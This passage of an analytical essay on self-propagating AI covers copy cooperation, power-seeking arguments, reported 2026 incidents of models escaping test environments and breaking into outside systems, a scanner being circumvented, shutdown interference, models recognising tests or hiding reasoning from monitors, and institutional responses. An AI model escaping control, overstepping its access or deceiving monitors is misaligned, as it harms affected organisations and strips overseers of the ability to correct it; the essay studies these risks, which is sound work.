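where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings, r is usually one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For exact copies r is 1, so selection would favour a copy that sacrificed itself whenever this helped another copy more than it cost. Cells in a human body cooperate partly for this reason. If copies gained different notes, tools or models, r would fall and the case for sacrifice would weaken.

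Hendrycks expects AIs to be more closely related to each other than to people, and so to favour each other over us. But he warns that evolution creates continual conflict, because selfish individuals can exploit generous ones. In a population like the Toronto worm, copies on weak machines depend on copies with powerful chips to do their reasoning. A variant that took this help and shared nothing in return could spread and leave the others worse off, until the arrangement broke down. The Toronto copies shared information because their designers built them to, so we can't tell from the experiment whether copies would choose to cooperate.

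Competition between copies would help defenders in some ways. Rivals would waste effort on each other and might expose each other. If breaking into new machines took many agents working together, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, a split into smaller groups could push R below 1. But competition would also reward the copies that spread most aggressively, and people might have to deal with many different AIs. A single cooperating population might be more powerful, but governments would have only one opponent to study or negotiate with.

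### Does an AI have any reason to spread?

Today's viruses spread without any motive because they descend from viruses that spread well. An AI that has never gone through this kind of selection would need a motive or some other reason to copy itself, so the comparison alone doesn't show that an escaped AI would spread. Boudry and the philosopher David Thorstad both doubt that advanced AI will have such a reason by default.

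Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, and the second is that many agents will therefore seek power. The argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that they will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An AI might have scruples that stop it from going that far. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

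Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on counting. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach one of nine other outcomes. If we assigned values to the ten outcomes at random, the agent would prefer shutdown to all the others only one time in ten. So under most possible sets of values, it would prefer to stay on.

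Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states, then by the same reasoning the agent's favourite outcome will be there 91% of the time. Either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Thorstad favours the second. Developers don't assign values at random, just as a person who helps an old lady across the street doesn't do so because they were lucky enough to avoid every set of values that favours robbing her.

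In his earlier paper on these theorems, Thorstad also describes a "wise fool problem", which is that the AI in these arguments is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why that would be wrong. As some evidence that language models do understand, he reports that GPT-4o refused, for sensible reasons, when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how it would behave as an agent halfway through a difficult task.

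In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry objects that people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to their own survival, while an AI system has a narrow target that somebody gave it and does nothing without a request. He argues that AI goals can be conditional and under outside control, so they need not come with a drive to survive.

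A reader of the Human Progress newsletter countered with a study in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. The reply was that the same models comply when the wording changes, which looks more like role-play than a lasting desire to stay alive. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, similarly attributes reports of self-preservation to models imitating human behaviour in their training data.

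The best answer to Boudry is that an agent might copy itself to complete an ordinary assignment, without any drive to survive. An agent on a long task keeps acting without waiting for the next question. A commenter on Boudry's essay cites an incident in which agents using OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter says the agents kept moving between online services over a weekend without human help. An agent could do this just by pursuing its assignment too single-mindedly.

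This also limits how far Thorstad's objection applies to self-propagation. He is right that it takes a strong argument to show that an agent that finds power useful would take over the world. But to start an outbreak, an agent would only have to make an unauthorised copy that could make more. Even if many agents had scruples against this, one without them could be enough. Suppose 1,000 agents are running outside their developers' control, and only one copies itself. If its copies double in number every three days and nobody removes them, they outnumber the other 999 agents after 30 days.

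However, an agent that copied itself to finish a job might stop when the job was done or when somebody told it to, so it would be easier to recall than one whose goal was to keep its power. The drive to spread therefore matters more to how long an outbreak would last and how much harm it would do than to whether it could begin.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may not help much with predicting behaviour unless we know an agent's goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, it is least informative about a newly escaped AI with a few copies, and becomes more informative if the AI gets close to being unstoppable, when it might be too late to learn from watching it.

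None of these doubts applies to an AI worm that somebody launches on purpose, because it can follow its author's instructions without wanting anything. Bales and colleagues note that people might also deliberately give an AI power-seeking goals, and then the problem would not depend on instrumental convergence.

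## Could institutions respond faster than it spreads?

To stop a self-propagating AI, people have to notice it, work out what it is and who is behind it, decide what to do, get other countries to help, and remove the copies. The delays add up, so saving a day at any stage shortens the whole response by a day.

AI systems got into other people's computers and websites several times in 2026. The dates of those incidents give some idea of how long it takes people to notice a misbehaving AI and then deal with it, although none of these AIs was spreading in the meantime.

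### Detection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked the records of 141,006 of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

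Anthropic started the search on 23 July and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The records had existed all along, but nobody had reviewed them thoroughly enough. A later search of 481 million records brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

In one of the incidents, an automatic system reacted much faster than people did. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used what it obtained there to get further into the company's systems.

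Anthropic reported more cases in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip went into spam, so the police had no reason to think it was unusual. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

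People would probably notice a spreading AI sooner than they noticed these incidents, because each new copy gives them another chance. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per day of prompting a report. A single copy would stay hidden for 100 days on average. But if the number of copies doubles every three days, we should expect the first report after about two weeks, when there are about 24 copies. If each copy were a hundred times less likely to prompt a report, the AI would stay hidden only about 20 days longer, but by then it would have about 2,300 copies. This assumes that whoever receives the first report understands it, which did not happen in Philadelphia.

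### Attribution

Anthropic could tell that its own models were responsible because it had a record of everything they did. A copy running on a stolen computer would not send such records to its developer. If the copy used an open-weight model, identifying the model would not reveal who had launched the copy, or whether anyone had.

RAND ran an exercise on a worldwide cyberattack four times and found that participants favoured "mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A government that acted before it knew who was responsible might therefore need to reverse its response, and might not be able to.

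Many participants also thought current capabilities would not be enough. If a rogue AI was responsible, they said, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. They wanted faster technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. But the scenario began with a global attack, so it is weak evidence of how officials would handle an outbreak caught early.

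Establishing legal responsibility takes longer still. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that existing technical standards can confirm that an agent has permission to use a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for what it does. Courts settle such questions slowly and after the fact. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged cyberattacks. This was almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, even though everyone already knew which company had built the models.

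Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every agent to a responsible person or organisation, who could withdraw its authority while it was running. Companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This might make it harder for an escaped AI to earn money or rent servers, but it would not stop the AI from breaking into machines. The registry would also burden people who run harmless agents.

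### Decisions and borders

Companies can quickly make decisions about their own systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also paused some training, and OpenAI paused some work on its models.

Decisions about other people's machines require more people to agree. The group fighting Conficker, for example, had to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to block the worm's addresses. Governments have started to prepare for AI incidents by making companies report them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets deadlines for these reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

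| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
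| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines start only when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the three months between April and July. California also counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury or falls under a separate category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI that was quietly copying itself might not qualify.

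The EU code fits this danger better because it explicitly covers models that copy out their own weights. Even so, five days is enough for four doublings at the Toronto worm's speed. A report also only informs a government, which must then decide what to do and find the power to do it.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help establish who was responsible for an attack. If an attack seemed to come from Chinese computers, American officials could ask about it before deciding how to respond, and Chinese officials could explain that they had lost control of an AI or were under attack themselves. But each side would have to believe the other, and a government might not want to admit that it had lost control.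 Both countries would also still have to act on their own territory to remove copies of the AI.

### Removal and the repair backlog

Anthropic started notifying the three organisations affected by its July incidents three days after finding the incidents, but it still hadn't reached one of them when it published its report. A spreading AI could leave copies on computers belonging to thousands of owners, many of them much harder to identify than a company with a website.

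Responders would also have to fix the flaws that let the AI in, or it could return to machines they had cleaned. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Finding flaws seems easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

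Both counts measure the vulnerability of the world's computers only indirectly. The number of recorded flaws rises when people look harder, even if the software has not changed, and a reported flaw is on its way to being fixed. Many of the 4,866 reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws before anyone updated the ledger. A flaw in an obscure program also counts the same as one in an operating system that a billion people use. To predict whether a worm could spread, we would need to know how many machines still had a flaw that it could use.

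VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but because the total has grown, the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Repair can speed up too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Owners then have to install the fixes, and the Toronto worm showed that an AI can use a public warning to learn how to attack those who have not.

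### RAND's global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three last resorts that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and AI that fights the rogue AI. It assumes that the rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

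The pulses would come from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have comparable protection. Nobody can know how well the method would work on real electronics without trying it.

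The pulses could also destroy power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met, especially globally.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together. One way would be to get the largest network operators to stop carrying traffic, but most are probably outside the United States. The American government has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the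 address records. An AI could also avoid lookups by using numerical addresses directly.

Responders could also disconnect the internet physically. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some data would still get through by satellite and private connections.

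Any effective internet shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and the military. It would slow the AI without removing any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

The remaining option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes programs that would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete its copies. Defenders could give these programs whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its machines. Vermeer considers this option more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

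Using a hunter/killer program would mean releasing a second self-propagating AI to stop the first. Its developers could include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Strict limits might cause the program to lose to an opponent that had none, but loosening them might let it escape control too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so governments should plan joint responses and focus on prevention. The analysis leaves out the local measures that responders would try first, such as isolating networks or cutting the power to a data centre, because they do not work on a global scale. It therefore gives good reason to think that governments have no dependable last resort, but it doesn't show how likely they are to need one.

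### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies can act before an emergency response is needed, by holding back a model that could spread. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety frameworks that set out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. The frameworks are voluntary, but they have influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

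Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed autonomous replication and adaptation among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that replication at the levels it first considered did not justify the stricter safeguards.

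Those levels were modest by current standards. In a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) mentions a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR later estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time. The two sets of tasks are different, but the original threshold would probably apply to Anthropic's best models today if the company had kept it.

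Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version took effect on 8 July and was still the newest listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. It has four thresholds, none of them for autonomous replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that can automate research in fields such as AI itself, and one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.

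The threshold for misaligned AI could cover some self-propagating systems. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. An AI that escaped from a major company might qualify, but a small model spreading through television boxes would not, because nobody relies on it for anything important.

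The main reason Anthropic gives for the rewrite is competition. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to meet its recommended standards regardless of what others do. It does promise to delay highly capable models as needed if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. Competition explains the weaker promise to pause, but the log's explanation for demoting replication still dates from 2024 and was about models much less capable than today's.

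Under its first framework, a test version from 2023, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower in the tracked risk categories after safeguards. In 2025 the company moved autonomous replication and adaptation to new research categories, which do not delay a release. OpenAI said that these abilities could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still developing threat models and better tests for them.

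OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, which covers part of the same danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in that category. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GovAI identified the lack of a similar ability as the main obstacle for worms. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards before release, so the framework may catch a model that could break into almost anything, but it is less likely to catch one that could spread only through badly protected devices.

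By then OpenAI was already rewriting its framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Companies can also act without any threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and it has no effect on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

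### Reasons to expect a faster response

The slow detection in July and the false tip in Philadelphia happened partly because nobody was watching closely, and the companies have since improved their monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and its monitoring automatically halts the work if a model reaches the internet.

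If these systems work as described, detection and decision could take seconds instead of months. But Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, so a company under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut back on monitoring. The systems also have to catch an escape before the model runs elsewhere, because OpenAI's stop instruction would not reach a copy on another company's server.

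Cloud companies could shut down some of those copies, because they know which machines they own and who is paying for them. They can disconnect a customer within hours, or sooner if they have decided in advance what evidence they need. Defenders can use AI to search for signs of intrusion across many machines, much as Anthropic searched its records. Both methods would work better in data centres than on household devices, which their owners rarely monitor and nobody else has the authority to switch off.

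Slow spread would give defenders more time. If vulnerable machines were rare enough for the Toronto worm to double only every 25 days, one copy would become about a dozen in the three months that Anthropic took to notice its first incident. If the worm spread as fast as it did in the laboratory, defenders would have to respond much sooner, and they would not know at first whether the spread was slow or fast.

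The AI may also be easier to stop than the argument assumes. In the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after it had identified the target as real, while Anthropic's newest model, an internal research version, stopped at that point. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a few uncontrolled cases. Still, a model that stops by itself needs no outside response, provided that nobody has trained this restraint out of it.

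## Can developers learn enough before a failure that cannot be undone?

Outside help would matter less if developers found a system's faults while they could still switch it off. Many people in the field think they can, by making mistakes early, on systems too weak to do lasting harm, and applying the lessons to the next, slightly stronger system. If this works, the argument against relying on trial and error is much weaker, because most errors would happen while people could still recover from them.

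### The case for learning step by step

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, explains why the company adopted this plan. Alignment means getting an AI to act as its developers and users intend. OpenAI used to expect AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then learn little in advance, so the best policy would be to treat every system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially held back GPT-2, a language model that now looks very weak. It now expects a long series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last, so it aims to "learn from the current system".

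Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement inclined OpenAI to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

In staged release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer gives a system users, tools and freedom in steps and checks the results after each one. Suppose a model tries to get around its restrictions once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of revealing this. If the company then lets its staff use the model for 50,000 tasks, it should expect about five attempts, which is enough to notice and study. If it had instead released the model straight after the test to customers who gave it 100 million tasks a day, it would have faced about 10,000 attempts on the first day.

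Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra in this way, offering the model broadly but at first limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can take such steps only before publication, because afterward everyone has access to the whole model.

The method worked much as intended on a model that OpenAI had trained to work for very long periods without help. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), when staff began using the model under limited, monitored conditions, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner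 blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and openly explained what it was doing.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence is not. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

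Trial and error worked here, and it helped that the model did not hide what it was doing. But OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, and the next day it disclosed a more serious failure during testing, the Hugging Face break-in.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that researchers can learn about dangerous failures before they happen. He points out that researchers can build toy versions of the failures they fear. He also expects AI to speed up safety research before becoming catastrophically dangerous. He doubts that systems would hide their abilities while waiting for a chance to cause trouble, because training rewards impressive work and would select against any system that held back. This last argument is weaker for a system that works hard and hides only its goals.

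Christiano, however, thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary caution will make organisations want to see a system perform reliably on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They say developers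 can look inside a model, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on defences elsewhere, such as better cybersecurity.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero and that research can help people find out. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which.

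Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less well to self-propagating AI than to most AI. It concerns systems that people choose to trust with more access, whereas an escaped system or a worm takes access nobody gave it. They also expect accidents to cause mostly local harm, as with nuclear power, so each country has its own reasons to be careful. An AI that copied itself across borders would weaken those reasons. The defences they recommend would still help, because a patched machine keeps out a worm whether a person or an AI launched it.

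AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI. If adoption were fast, organisations would have less time to try systems out on unimportant tasks.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". A critical try, in his sense, means running a system that is capable enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. He accepts that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but argues that they cannot go back and correct a mistake on the critical try. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years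 which ideas were right.

He gives several reasons why lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. Developers can train a system only where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to extend to situations it was not trained on. Some faults may appear only in highly capable systems, and faults that seem fixed may return.

A system may behave well to deceive the people checking it, and this fault makes other faults harder to find. If deception is about average in how early it appears, around half of the other faults will first appear after it.

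Christiano accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. He complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Yudkowsky does not go as far as the second claim in *AGI Ruin*, so they disagree about how much the lessons from earlier failures would help.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He expects disaster anyway if they fail to solve it, but if they succeed, they can then study the other faults. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He thinks that producing faults early helps only if researchers foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the real thing.

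Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes the same difficulty as "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point developers may rely on an AI to turn down an option that would let it escape their control. They can't safely test this by giving it the real option, so they have to infer what it would do from cases where a bad choice does no lasting harm.

Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Engineers have also got some complex projects right on the first try that mattered, such as the Moon landing. But he lists five problems that make the inference harder for AI:

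- Developers may be unable to judge whether the AI's behaviour is good, for example because its work is too complicated to check.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still be unable to prevent it, as when users talk today's models out of their rules.
- They cannot create some of the situations they would like to test, such as how the AI would act if it were much more intelligent.
- The AI may be trying to undermine the tests.
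- Developers do not understand how the AI reaches its decisions.

Developers also have fewer safe ways to test AI as it improves. An AI that is very good at hacking, for instance, may be able to do something dangerous on almost any computer that developers could use to test it.

On the other hand, researchers can experiment on AI far more freely than on people. They can test one model in a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time to find out what causes bad behaviour, and use other AI to help with the analysis. Carlsmith suggests that developers first get an AI to follow instructions where mistakes are safe, and make sure it is not faking. They would then have to establish that it would also follow instructions in dangerous situations, and write instructions that rule out going rogue. He describes this as what a solution would have to achieve, not as a solution itself.

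Each new kind of dangerous situation is also a new try. If each try had a 99% chance of going safely, the chance that 20 in a row all go safely would be 82%. At 95% each, it would fall to 36%. These figures hold only if the tries are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. As Carlsmith notes, an early success is evidence that the method works, and a safe and capable AI could help with the next try.

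### How alike are systems before and after they could succeed?

All these authors agree that developers can learn something from weaker systems, but they disagree about how closely a system that cannot escape human control resembles one that can.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expanded the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe the central difficulty as "the gap between before and after". *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes this phrase and objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. If AI improves gradually, developers should see increasingly large failures and be able to learn from each.

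Yudkowsky and Soares think that even gradual development must eventually move from conditions where failure can be corrected to conditions where it cannot. They compare the problem to testing a future dictator by making the person pretend mayor of a town. The townspeople can throw out a pretend mayor who abuses the job, so good behaviour may show only that the candidate knows this. Once in command of the army, the same person could resist removal, which was not possible during the test.

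One reply is that nobody would move an AI straight from a simulated role to absolute power. Companies already give AI agents real work, and the length of the tasks has grown from minutes to hours. A treacherous agent would have to hide its intentions perfectly each time it was given more responsibility, while still making mistakes at other things.

Improving models in small steps reduces the difference between one model and the next. But the same model can get a real chance to escape without changing, for example when somebody connects it to more powerful machines. A system with good goals should continue to behave well when that happens, but one that behaved well only because misbehaviour would not benefit it has no reason to.

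For self-propagating AI, where the gap falls also depends on defenders, because an escape that good defences could reverse might be permanent with worse ones. Better patching and monitoring would let developers survive larger mistakes and learn from them. Because defences matter, an AI could also become impossible to recall well before it was superintelligent. The critical try for this kind of failure might then come earlier than the one Yudkowsky has in mind, though the harm would probably be smaller.

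Rapid progress may also limit what developers can learn from earlier models. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a year-old model could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the newest one can. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. According to a Lawfare review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle three questions, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

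### Why good test results can mislead

Charles Ofria studies evolution using digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how he tried to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested mutants in an isolated environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents.

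The copying rate in the main population held steady for a while, then unexpectedly began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying, so they seemed harmless in the test and resumed copying afterwards.

He then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. This helped, but the organisms kept getting faster because some now varied their behaviour. An organism that did a speed-boosting task only half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

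More tests would help against the second trick, because an organism that revealed its speed half of the time would pass ten separate tests about once in a thousand tries. But an organism that recognised tests could pass any number of them. None of the organisms intended to deceive anyone. Ofria removed the ones that failed, so any that passed survived, whatever the reason. Developers who retrain a model until it passes their tests may select for test recognition in the same way.

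A language model has more clues that it is being tested than Ofria's organisms did, because tests are often noticeably artificial. Some evidence comes from security tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Claude Mythos 5.

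The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were in a test. We can't tell from this whether the newer models are safer or just better at noticing tests. The institute also told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the attack rate. Either the model did not believe the statement, or believing it made no difference.

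A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so its statements are only a rough measure of whether it has. Developers have also relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites anonymous sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for their monitors. The article does not report how often this happens.

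Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed situations from its own staff's work. They can also keep monitoring a system after testing it. Ofria discovered the trick because he was still measuring the main population. Monitoring works only if the first misbehaviour outside the test is small enough to recover from.

### Will there be a warning shot?

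A warning shot is a failure serious enough to change people's behaviour but small enough to recover from. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) gives the example of Apollo 1, whose three astronauts died in 1967 when their cabin caught fire during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to its probable causes, such as damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded.

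Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot learn as much from a failure because they do not know what went wrong inside the model and can only retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI's long-running model is a partial counterexample. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and training the new model to remember them helped it stay within its limits for longer.

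People can also receive a clear warning and do little about it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as the cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, yet governments did not stop the riskiest virus research worldwide. People may draw the wrong lesson, too. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to build stronger AI quickly to defend against the next attack.

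In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to warning signs from AI until then as more or less "a collective shrug". Companies responded more strongly to the break-ins of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about safety as their models grew more capable.

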